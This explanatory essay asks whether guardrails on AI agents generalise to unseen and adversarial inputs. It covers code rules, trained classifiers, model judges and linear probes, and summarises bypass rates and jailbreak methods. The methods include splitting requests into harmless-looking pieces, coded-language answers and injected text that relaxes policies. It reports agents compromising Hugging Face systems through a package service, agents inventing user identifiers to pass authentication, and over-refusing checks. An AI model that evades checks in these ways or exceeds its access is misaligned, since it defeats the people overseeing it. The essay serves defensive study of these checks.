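# Whether rule-based constraints in AI agents hold on unseen and adversarial inputs

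## What is a rule check in an AI agent, and what would it mean for it to generalise?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that can, for example, look up an order, issue a refund, send an email or delete a file. Developers give these agents written rules, but language models do not follow them reliably, so many developers also add a rule check, a component that compares an input, an output or a proposed action with the rules and can block it. Researchers and vendors use the names guardrail, gate, shield and monitor for similar components.

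Developers write, train or tune a check using the cases they can think of. Once deployed, it has to work on whatever customers, web pages and attackers produce. A check generalises if it still blocks what it should block and allows the rest on inputs that weren't used to make it.

### One turn of the loop

Take a shop whose agent handles returns under two rules. The agent may refund only to the customer's original payment method, and only after the customer has confirmed the details. This is a simplified form of the retail policy that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) use in *τ²-Bench*, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and change a mock database. (The full policy also lets a refund go to a gift card already on the customer's account.)

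*LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a run of one task from that benchmark. A customer who received two tablets asks to return the more expensive one for a refund to a credit card. The agent's model takes this message as input, reasons about it and calls some read-only tools, which return the order record and other results as text. According to the record, the customer paid with a gift card. The agent still offers to refund $989.70 to the customer's Mastercard, and the customer agrees. The agent then proposes a tool call, which is a structured request to carry out the refund. No money has moved yet. If the tool runs, the database changes, a result returns to the agent, and the next turn begins.

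A developer can put a check at any of these points. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes checks on the user's input, on the final output, and on the arguments and results of a tool call. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its rules forbid), adds checks inside the model, which look for suspicious patterns in its internal activations as it computes. These require access to the model's internals, which most customers of a commercial model lack. Only a check on the proposed tool call can examine the exact action before it happens. *LedgerAgent* puts its policy layer there, where it intercepts the proposed change and returns a reason to the model, in this case that the destination was wrong even though the customer had confirmed.

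A person can also approve each action by hand at that point. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary approval requests in a coding session. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, but their rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

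### Program, classifier, judge

A code rule is a deterministic program over named facts, such as an amount or an account owner, so the same facts always give the same verdict. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a consequence. For the shop, the trigger would be a call to the refund tool, the condition would be that the destination differs from the original payment method or that no confirmation is on record, and the consequence would be a stop. The language also allows milder consequences, such as asking the user or making the agent re-examine its plan. A rule gives its verdict within milliseconds, and anyone can read the rule to see why it reached that verdict.

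A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to score text as permitted or forbidden, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. The boundary between permitted and forbidden text comes from the examples rather than from a written definition. If a shop trained a classifier on past refund conversations, the boundary would depend on what those conversations contained.

A model judge is a language model that reads the rules at run time and gives a verdict. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) work this way, taking the developer's policy as part of their input. So does the check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a prompt with more than twenty default rules on what to block, a list of exceptions, and a slot where users state which systems they trust. Anthropic calls this check a classifier, and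 others use such terms just as loosely. Wang, Ji and colleagues count the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic updated in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) among checks based on language models, although their rules enter through training. For generalisation, what a check is called matters less than whether its rules are in a program, a model's weights, or a model's prompt when it gives a verdict.

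Many rules for agents have no check that enforces them. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* is text in the agent's instructions, and the airline policy states that the booking interface does not verify the conditions, so the agent must. If the model gets a condition wrong, the tool runs anyway and no error appears. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found many such silent failures in the airline tasks. Adding deterministic checks before execution raised the success rate of gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, from 29.6% to 42.0%.

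Developers can also train rules into an agent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic trains its models towards. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, classifies such training as a form of enforcement. Training can make an agent less likely to propose a forbidden refund, but it cannot block one that the agent has already proposed.

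### From keyword filters to agent checks

The simplest filters for conversations with language models are also code rules. They match keywords or regular expressions, so they check only whether the text contains a matching string. They take little compute and are easy to inspect, but Wang, Ji and colleagues note that they are less reliable against attacks that depart from known patterns. Their survey also lists three other kinds of conversation filter: classifiers for harmful text from 2022, filters from 2023 that flag statistically improbable prompts (useful mainly against attacks that append unreadable strings), and, from the end of 2023, language models such as Llama Guard that assess both prompt and answer.

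Checks on actions also developed separately in control and formal methods. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a "shield" that corrects a learning agent's action only when the action would break a safety specification.

The two traditions met once language models had tools. *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, still relied on the agent's instructions for the confirmation rule. *AgentSpec* followed in March 2025, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) lists several related systems. Progent compares the arguments of each tool call with a policy. VeriGuard verifies a policy offline and then uses it to monitor the agent. Agent-C and TemporalGuard have rules about the order of events. In August 2026, Anthropic's model judge replaced the approval prompt as the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans.

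### Four claims in one

"The refund rule generalises" bundles four claims together, and each can fail while the other three hold.

In one sense, a rule check generalises if the written rule covers the new case. *TACT-Bench* (2026) has a retail agent that can issue store credit and reissue gift card balances as well as refund purchases. These actions are legitimate when the account already holds a matching approval. In the hostile version of the task, the customer tries to obtain value through one of them without that approval. A check that fires only on the refund tool would handle every refund correctly but still let the customer take money as store credit or a gift card balance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what its writers intended.

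The check must also use the right facts. If it relies on the agent's own account of whether the customer confirmed, any error or manipulation of the agent becomes an error in the check. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) traces most of the tasks that agents completed in breach of the rules to user identifiers the models had made up, which got them past mandatory authentication. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and all tool results from what its judge reads, so that neither can influence its decision. But when an agent acts on a job number the user never mentioned, the judge then cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

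Even with the right rule and the right facts, the check must still reach the correct verdict. Code rules fail at this mostly because of bugs, but for a model judge it can be the hardest part. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its judge had identified the danger but misjudged consent, treating a vague request to tidy something up as permission for a destructive step. In the shop example, a judge would make the same mistake if it treated a customer's agreement to return the tablet as agreement to where the money is sent.

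Finally, every consequential action has to pass through the check. OpenAI warns that in its framework, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool checks only on the tools that carry them. It advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which this requirement was not met. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off, agents could not connect to the internet directly, but a shared service for software packages could make requests for them. They used it to reach and compromise systems at Hugging Face.

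The claims form a single argument. If an action took effect, it passed the check. If it passed, it satisfies the written rule on the facts the check had. If those facts are true, it satisfies the written rule in reality. If the written rule covers the case, the shop would accept the action. A proof of soundness shows that everything a check allows satisfies its specification. This establishes the second step, but the other three must be shown by other means.

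### Unseen and adversarial inputs

An unseen input differs from the cases that shaped the check, but nobody intends any harm. For example, whoever wrote a refund rule may never have considered a customer who paid half by gift card and half by credit card. An adversarial input is designed to make the check or the agent fail. It may come from the customer or from text planted in material the agent reads (prompt injection).

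Unseen and adversarial inputs call for different measurements. Let m(x) be the probability that the check misses a violation on input x. For unseen inputs, the relevant measure is the average of m(x) over the situations the agent will meet, which may be distributed differently from the ones its developers sampled. For adversarial inputs, it is the largest value of m(x) over everything an attacker can send. Wang, Ji and colleagues define the attacker's aim in this second way, as the supremum of the probability of a harmful response over all possible prompts, but they measure wrongful blocking as the share of ordinary queries that are blocked. A wording that defeats the check and appears once in ten thousand conversations barely changes the average, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

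A score on attacks that the developers have never seen is still an average over the attacks in the set. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack its judge, strengthened the judge, and had Apollo test it again, partly on attacks withheld from Anthropic. Over the seen and withheld attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of success, an attacker would get through with probability 1 − 0.93ⁿ after n attempts, or about 20% after three and 77% after twenty. Attackers who learn from each refusal should do better than that. Claude Code reverts to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, which limits the attempts in one session but not the number of sessions. Anthropic cautions against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, but it would be a worse mistake to judge protection against attackers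 by a miss rate from ordinary use.

### Missed violations and false positives

A check can err by allowing a forbidden action (a missed violation) or by blocking a permitted one (a false positive). Reducing one kind of error can increase the other, as happened with Claude Code's judge. Its fast first stage, which is instructed to block when in doubt, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first flags, cut false positives to 0.4% but raised missed violations to 17%. The 17% figure is much less certain than the 0.4% because it is based on 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

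A check can easily avoid either allowing harmful actions or blocking safe ones if it doesn't have to avoid both. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) observes that a check can eliminate harmful actions by refusing every action. For example, a shop agent that never gives refunds will never break the refund rule, whether inputs are familiar, unseen or adversarial. Its perfect record doesn't show whether the check can distinguish proper refunds from improper ones. The paper's remedy is to also report the share of safe actions that the check allows.

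Real systems can come close to the degenerate case. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% in a deployment that gave agents no permission to change anything, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

Even when a check blocks the right actions, the customer's task may go unfinished, because the agent still has to find a permitted way to complete it. In Sah's experiments on retail and airline tasks, checks intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks successfully and within the rules. The recovery rate after a block ranged from 21% in simpler tasks to almost zero in complex retail ones. Dantas and colleagues note that this finding comes from a single study and needs replication. The study also used two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and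 GLM-4-9B, and more capable agents may recover more often. Anthropic says that when its judge blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user, though it gives no rate.

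## Do rules written as program code hold in situations their authors did not foresee?

A rule written as code still works in an unforeseen situation if it doesn't depend on whatever is new. A refund rule that checks amounts and account numbers works equally well whether the customer writes in Welsh or English. But it doesn't cover a payment tool that the shop added later.

### How a code rule runs

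In the AgentSpec language, a rule's trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. Its condition is a list of predicates, functions that return true or false. If all of them return true, the rule counts as violated and its enforcement action follows. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the agent must ask the user before making a bank transfer to someone who is not a family member.

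AgentSpec joins predicates with "and", so the shop's two refund conditions are easiest to write as two rules:

```
rule @refund_destination
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    !is_original_payment_method
enforce
    stop
end

rule @refund_confirmation
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    !customer_confirmed
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Most of the rules' logic is in their predicates. The first predicate would fetch the order from the database, read the payment method on record and compare it with the destination in the proposed call. For the customer who paid by gift card and asked for a refund to a Mastercard, the two differ, so the rule blocks the refund. If the destination is right and a confirmation is on record, neither rule fires and the refund goes ahead.

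### New wording

*Reason Less, Verify More* defines its checks, which it calls gates, as functions of the tool's name, the call's arguments and the state of the database, but not of the conversation. Two conversations that lead to the same proposed call on the same database therefore get the same verdict. A customer may talk the agent into proposing a forbidden refund, but the customer's wording doesn't affect whether the gate blocks it. For a given forbidden call, the miss probability m(x) is the same for all wordings, so an attacker's best wording is no more likely than an average one to get the call past the gate. If the rule and the facts it uses are correct, this probability is zero.

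One task in the airline benchmark tests this directly by having a customer give false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents handled the task correctly in all 16 runs with the gates in place, and in at most one in 16 without them.

Wording matters again when a rule checks text instead of structured data. When Wang and colleagues applied AgentSpec to a coding agent, the predicates searched the source code the agent was about to run for text such as a deletion command. They concede that tracing how data flows through the program would be more accurate, since programmers can write the same deletion in many ways. *VEPA* (2026) turns each action into a record with fields such as recipient, purpose and authorisation. A language model fills in some of these fields, including purpose, so a rule that checks the purpose is deterministic only after the model has filled it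 in.

The shop's second rule has this weakness because the customer's confirmation may exist only as a sentence in the chat. The other facts it needs are available to the code, since the amount and destination are arguments of the call and the original payment method is in the database. A button that writes the confirmation to the database would fix this, and it would be worth adding because missing confirmations are common. The guard in *LEANGUARD* stopped 572 calls for lack of authorisation, and 338 of them were changes the customer had not confirmed.

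### Familiar cases and held-out ones

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, including a coding agent that received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The coding agent proposed to run a program in response to 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report "over 90%", which matches the data if one leaves out two categories whose 58 programs turned out not to contain the relevant flaw. Most of the remaining misses were in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged 3 of 25 programs. The researchers also inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 of them run as harmless.

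With the rules in place, a household robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, whereas without them it completed as many as 79% in one category. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In driving simulations, rules taken from earlier work prevented all eight kinds of traffic violation. These results show that the language can express useful rules, but they are weak evidence about unseen inputs, because the coding rules were written from descriptions of the same risks used to test them.

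A second experiment comes closer to testing rules on unforeseen cases. OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, and the experiment tested them on the rest. The rules caught 87% of the risky code. For the robot, they had a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%, so they missed nearly three hazards in ten. The paper also describes the 96% as the share of risky cases stopped, which is hard to reconcile with that recall. For driving, where o1 saw no examples, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

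These failed rules were either too narrow or too broad. A rule meant to protect critical system files covered only the files named in the examples, so similar files in the same directories were unprotected. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. A rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

The paper's pouring rule is better. It stops the robot from pouring onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet. This single rule covered 96 risky scenarios. It would also protect an appliance that nobody had thought of, but it would leave a new kind of plant unwatered until someone added it to the list.

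### When no rule fires

If the shop later gives its agent a tool for issuing store credit, neither refund rule will run when the agent uses it. An existing tool can leave the same gap if the author overlooked one of its effects. For example, an exchange tool may pay out the difference when the new item is cheaper.

A rule can also fail because a fact it needs is missing. If an order imported from an old system has no payment method on record, the predicate may crash, and the surrounding code then determines whether the call goes ahead. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, a call goes ahead if its gate crashes. This prevents bugs in the gates from blocking legitimate work, but for refunds it would be safer to stop and ask a person.

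*NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls. A separate hand-written checker then searched the transcripts for violations these checks had missed. The violation rate per state-changing call fell 26-fold in the airline domain and 4.5-fold in retail. With one exception, the remaining violations occurred because the compiled rules left out a policy clause or a tool to which a clause applied. In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two missing clauses, one of which covered the refund destination.

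Developers can add a rule after each such discovery. *VEPA* warns that a new rule may overturn decisions the old policy got right, so developers need to retest earlier cases after each change.

### Default-allow and default-deny

The default determines what happens to a call that no rule matches. Under default-allow, every call runs unless a rule forbids it. AgentSpec works this way, although an author can write a list of exceptions into a predicate, as in the pouring rule. Under default-deny, a call runs only if some rule permits it and none forbids it. The new store-credit tool would work at once under default-allow, but default-deny would block it. Default-deny therefore turns many missed violations into false positives, which customers and staff will notice and report, whereas a missed violation may never be discovered.

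A list of permitted tools would catch none of the violations in the test cases of *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), because every one uses a permitted tool, for example a transfer tool with an amount above the limit. To catch them, a check must cover arguments, resources or the state of the system.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) combines default-deny with the principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions its current task needs. A language model writes a policy from the user's request. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed, the first policy permits only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy.

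A solver, which is a program that decides logical formulas, then compares the old and new policies. If the old policy already allows every call that the new one allows, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink. If one of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, no rule permits that call. Even if the policy-writing model follows the instruction and proposes a rule that permits the call, the solver will classify the proposal as an expansion, which needs approval.

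Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. In these runs the approver accepted every expansion of the policy, so the results are better evidence about the policy-writing model than about the solver's guarantee. The initial policy, with no updates, lowered the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, and human review of the policies lowered it to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a person might actually read them.

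*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax those policies. The approval step can prevent such relaxation only if the approver sometimes refuses it.

Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest and that attacks arrive through the material the agent reads. But at a shop, the user may be trying to cheat, and a policy derived from a dishonest request could permit a dishonest refund. The refund rule would have to go into Progent's generic policy, which people write by hand and whose prohibitions task policies cannot override. Progent also does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as steering an agent towards one of several valid products.

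### Gates on customer-service tasks

*Reason Less, Verify More* tested four small gates on 50 airline tasks, with five runs of each task. The gates blocked ineligible cancellations, wrongly priced baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent had not read. At least one gate fired in 83 of the 250 runs. On the 26 tasks where a gate fired, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. This suggests that the gates caused the overall gain.

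The gates varied widely in accuracy. In a pooled audit, the cancellation gate blocked 161 calls and was right every time, while the baggage gate blocked 42 and was right twice. Because the gates are deterministic, one that makes a mistake will repeat it whenever the same facts recur. Of the five candidate gates, removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, and removing any of the others raised it.

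Even when a gate correctly blocked a call, the agent sometimes still failed the task. In one task, the agent ran into the same gate repeatedly and failed all five runs. With the stronger gpt-5.2, the gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, but success fell on three tasks where they fired. The gates did not help on eight retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden calls. Success there fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the paper attributes most of it to a bug that rejected corrected retries.

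Repeating the main airline experiment with new random seeds gave almost the same result, a gain of 12.3 percentage points compared with the original 12.4. But the repetition used the same tasks, and no separate set of tasks was available for testing the finished gates. The result is solid evidence that code rules can stop known violations, though it does not show how well the gates would work on airline requests outside the benchmark.

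*GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and finance. In 182 of the scenarios, the tools returned altered responses, for example with errors, missing data or injected instructions. The best combination of model and framework scored 74.8% overall. The paper then added three checks before each tool call, for invalid arguments, skipped tools and irrelevant calls. With Claude Opus 4.5 on one framework, the checks corrected 30 of 151 failures (19.9%) and turned 2 of 429 successes (0.5%) into failures.

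Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs all three checks that the paper calls "rule-based", and it reads the whole conversation. The 19.9% is therefore a result for model judges, not for rules written as code. Sonnet 4.5 also helped build the scenarios and scored the results, though its scores matched human ones in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

Opus 4.5 left out a required tool call in nearly half of its failures. A code rule can refuse to book a meeting until the agent has checked for conflicts, but if the agent stops early, there is no proposed call for the rule to block. AgentSpec's end-of-task trigger could catch the omission if the rule's author knew which calls the task required.

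### Threats that rules can and cannot decide

Yang (2026) argues in *AgentTrust* that some threats can't be caught by rules, however many are written. Yang divides dangerous actions into lexical threats, which contain a recognisable string such as a command that deletes a whole disk, and semantic threats, which look the same as harmless actions. For example, an agent may use the same command to read a stored password whether it is debugging a service or stealing the password, so no rule based only on the command's text can separate the two cases.

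Yang tested this by adding a pack of rules for cloud systems to an initial set of 170. On 189 new actions, the pack raised accuracy from 48% to 56%, while the three strongest model judges scored about 84% to 85%. He reports that the pack made no difference in the semantic categories, where accuracy stayed at 29% for database actions, 59% for monitoring and 50% for software packages.

His own results don't fully support that claim. The new rules raised accuracy from 52% to 65% on network traffic and from 36% to 48% on software deployment, two categories the table also labels as semantic. The 189 actions are split across eight categories, an average of about 24 each, so these gains may amount to about three actions each, and the zeros are just as imprecise.

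The argument is valid, but it applies to model judges too. If two actions are the same string, a judge given only the string cannot tell them apart either. It also needs information such as the destination, the data being sent or the reason for the request. A code rule can often use these facts too, if someone supplies them as data. Yang's rules match patterns in the text and parameters of an action and do not look anything up in a trusted database.

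The airline cancellation gate does look up booking details. Two cancellation calls can be identical except for the booking number, yet one is permitted and the other forbidden because of the fare, timing or insurance. This is close to a semantic threat by Yang's definition, but a code rule got all 161 of its blocks right. The limit on code rules is better described by which facts the system records. A shop can record who owns a card, but it is much harder to record why an engineer wanted a password, and a model that can read the surrounding conversation has a real advantage there.

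The results show that text-matching rules can perform much worse on new cases. The original rules scored 95.4%, after patches, on 630 actions from an earlier benchmark, but 48.1% on the 189 new ones, where they missed 53% of the dangerous actions and flagged 22% of the harmless ones. Part of the drop came from a harder mix of cases, since just over half of the new set were semantic threats.

### Violations built from permitted steps

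Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to $500 and requires a manager's approval above that. A customer claims $1,200, and the agent issues three refunds of $400. The rule allows all three because it checks each refund separately. A lower limit would only slow this down, because the agent could still reach the same total by issuing more refunds.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes cumulative violations, in which an action that is normally permitted becomes forbidden because of what came before it. For instance, an agent may generally be allowed to send a summary, but not one derived from raw invoice records. A check can recognise such a violation only by considering the proposed action together with earlier events or the origin of the data involved. The paper's monitor therefore keeps a trusted record of each operation's actual arguments, the resources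 involved and the observed effects, and works out the result of the next action before it runs.

Keeping a running total fixes the refund rule. Let S be the amount already refunded and a the new refund. The rule allows the new refund only if S + a ≤ 500. The first $400 refund passes, but the second would bring the total to $800, so it goes to a manager.

The author now has to decide what S covers. If S covers one order, a customer with three orders can still collect $1,200. If it covers one conversation, it resets to zero in the next one. If it counts only calls to the refund tool, it leaves out store credit. An agent can also propose two refunds at once, and both checks may read S = 0 before either payment goes through, so the check has to reserve the amount when it approves the refund.

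Other cumulative rules set the order of steps, which formal methods can express precisely. The guard in *LEANGUARD* blocked 411 out-of-order calls. In most of them, the agent tried to act before authenticating the customer or reading the relevant record.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes a blunter approach that forbids certain combinations of permissions in advance. A shop could decide that no agent may both read customer records and send email outside the company. This ban requires no record of earlier steps, but it would also prevent an agent from looking up a customer's address and emailing the courier about a lost parcel.

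## Do classifiers trained on written principles recognise new kinds of violation?

Rules about the meaning of text, such as a ban on helping someone make a chemical weapon, can't be checked against a database the way a rule about how a customer paid can. For these rules, Anthropic trains classifiers from a constitution, a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Language models turn the list into labelled examples, and the classifiers learn from those. They should then recognise violations that look nothing like the examples on the surface.

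The evidence that these classifiers recognise new kinds of violation is strongest when an attacker finds a new way to disguise a subject that the constitution covers. It is weaker for new formats, such as a log of an agent's tool calls. Developers may even have trained the classifier to ignore a harm that the constitution doesn't cover.

### From written rules to a threshold

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a constitution lists categories of harmful and harmless content. In the published example, which concerns chemical weapons, acquiring restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless. The harmless list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content.

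A language model without safety training then writes requests in all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out any refusals. To vary the examples without changing their meaning or labels, the researchers translate and paraphrase them, change the surrounding instructions, put them inside known jailbreaks, and combine these changes. They also add harmless examples from pools of ordinary requests and answers.

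The researchers then train two language models on this data. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and a short description of its task, but it learns the detailed categories from the examples. The output classifier reads only the answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer midway.

The researchers set the two classifiers' thresholds by trying many pairs and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was that blocking could rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

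### Where the generalisation should come from

Some of a classifier's ability to recognise new kinds of violation should come from variation in its training data. Training on the same forbidden request in many languages and disguises, always with the same label, encourages the classifier to rely on meaning rather than form. Sharma and colleagues found that more training data and more kinds of variation generally improved detection at a fixed false positive rate.

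The classifier also starts as a language model that has already learned a lot about chemistry, languages and codes. Larger models detected more jailbreaks, and larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on inputs disguised in unfamiliar ways. Models without safety training were the best starting point, probably because safety training had already given the others a separate standard for what counts as harmful.

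Harmless examples matter as much as harmful ones because they show where the forbidden category ends. Including the examples generated from the harmless list improved robustness by more than 40%. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an openly available classifier built in a similar way. The training data for an early version included translations of the harmful examples but not the harmless ones, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather with near certainty.

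The developers responded by pairing harmful examples with harmless ones that share their topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. They also kept each pair, with all its variants and translations, entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Otherwise, a classifier could do well on the test by recognising a topic from training.

### The first generation

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical weapons classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used disguises kept out of the training data. The classifiers cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's later summary. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones.

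All the attempts used the same ten questions, so the result covers new disguises but not new subjects. The disguises were new only to the input classifier, because the output classifier receives only the model's answers, which may look much like its training examples. The output classifier did better on the held-out attempts than on the familiar ones. The researchers suspect that the new disguises often garbled the answers, making them look more suspicious.

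The 0.38% is an average over traffic that is mostly unrelated to chemistry. The classifiers wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

Human attackers had already tested a prototype with a wider constitution, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports of flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that extracted detailed answers to ten questions. About 183 people took an active part, spending more than 3,000 hours by the paper's estimate. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports extracted all ten answers in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

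But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, a milder form of the over-refusal shown by the shop agent that never gives refunds. One reported jailbreak also seemed to succeed, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer. Anthropic's summary nevertheless counts one universal jailbreak (a single jailbreak that works across most forbidden requests in a domain) from bounty testing of the first generation.

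### Reading both sides of the exchange

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Some attackers split a request into pieces that looked harmless to the input classifier and left the model to reassemble them. Others got the model to answer in coded language, which looked harmless to an output classifier that had not seen the request. Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA's hardest questions fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with another. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

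*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 successor, replaces the pair with a single exchange classifier that reads the request and the answer together while the model is still writing. The developers let an ordinary input classifier see the answer as well, without giving it special training for this. The improvement therefore came from the additional information, and perhaps from having a larger model read the answers, but not from new examples of the attacks.

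Anthropic compared the systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against a rebuilt version of the old system, and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate is about half as high, but it costs 50% more to run.

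A two-stage cascade reduces the compute needed. A classifier about a third the size of the main one screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the main classifier, which determines whether to block them. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43. With newer models and other engineering improvements, total compute fell by a factor of 5.4.

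The drawback, as with Claude Code's two-stage judge, is that a violation gets through if either stage misses it. If the small classifier misses a fraction m₁ of violations and the main one misses a fraction m₂ of those it receives, the cascade misses m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂ of all violations. The small classifier therefore needs a low threshold for flagging.

Attackers in the bounty found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against the cascade, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of these attacks got answers to all eight questions with detail similar to an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty's failure to find one was weak evidence that none existed.

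### Linear probes

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the protected model's own activations. These are numbers that the model computes anyway as it processes each token. Let ψₜ be the list of activations at token t. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

pₜ = σ(W·ψₜ + b)

Here W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any score z into a number between 0 and 1. For a model with 46 layers, this calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

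Training the probe is harder than it looks from the formula, because each label covers a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations open with the same innocent chemistry question and only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, since one copy is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless".

*Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore weights the error at each position in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Positions with low average scores get almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. High average scores in a harmless conversation get a large weight, which trains the probe to avoid false alarms. Averaging also keeps one odd token from blocking an entire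 answer.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had never used for training. About 1.4% of the attacks got through, nearly as few as with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. The researchers chose the best weighting using the same exchanges on which they reported the result, which slightly overstates the combination's performance, but equal weights did almost as well.

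In the final system, the probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier. The verdict on those exchanges depends on a combined score:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

Anthropic ran this system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure in the paper includes all flagged queries, so some of them may have been real violations.

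### Comparing the four systems

Participants in the bounty for the final system spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 queries. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Relative cost of classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
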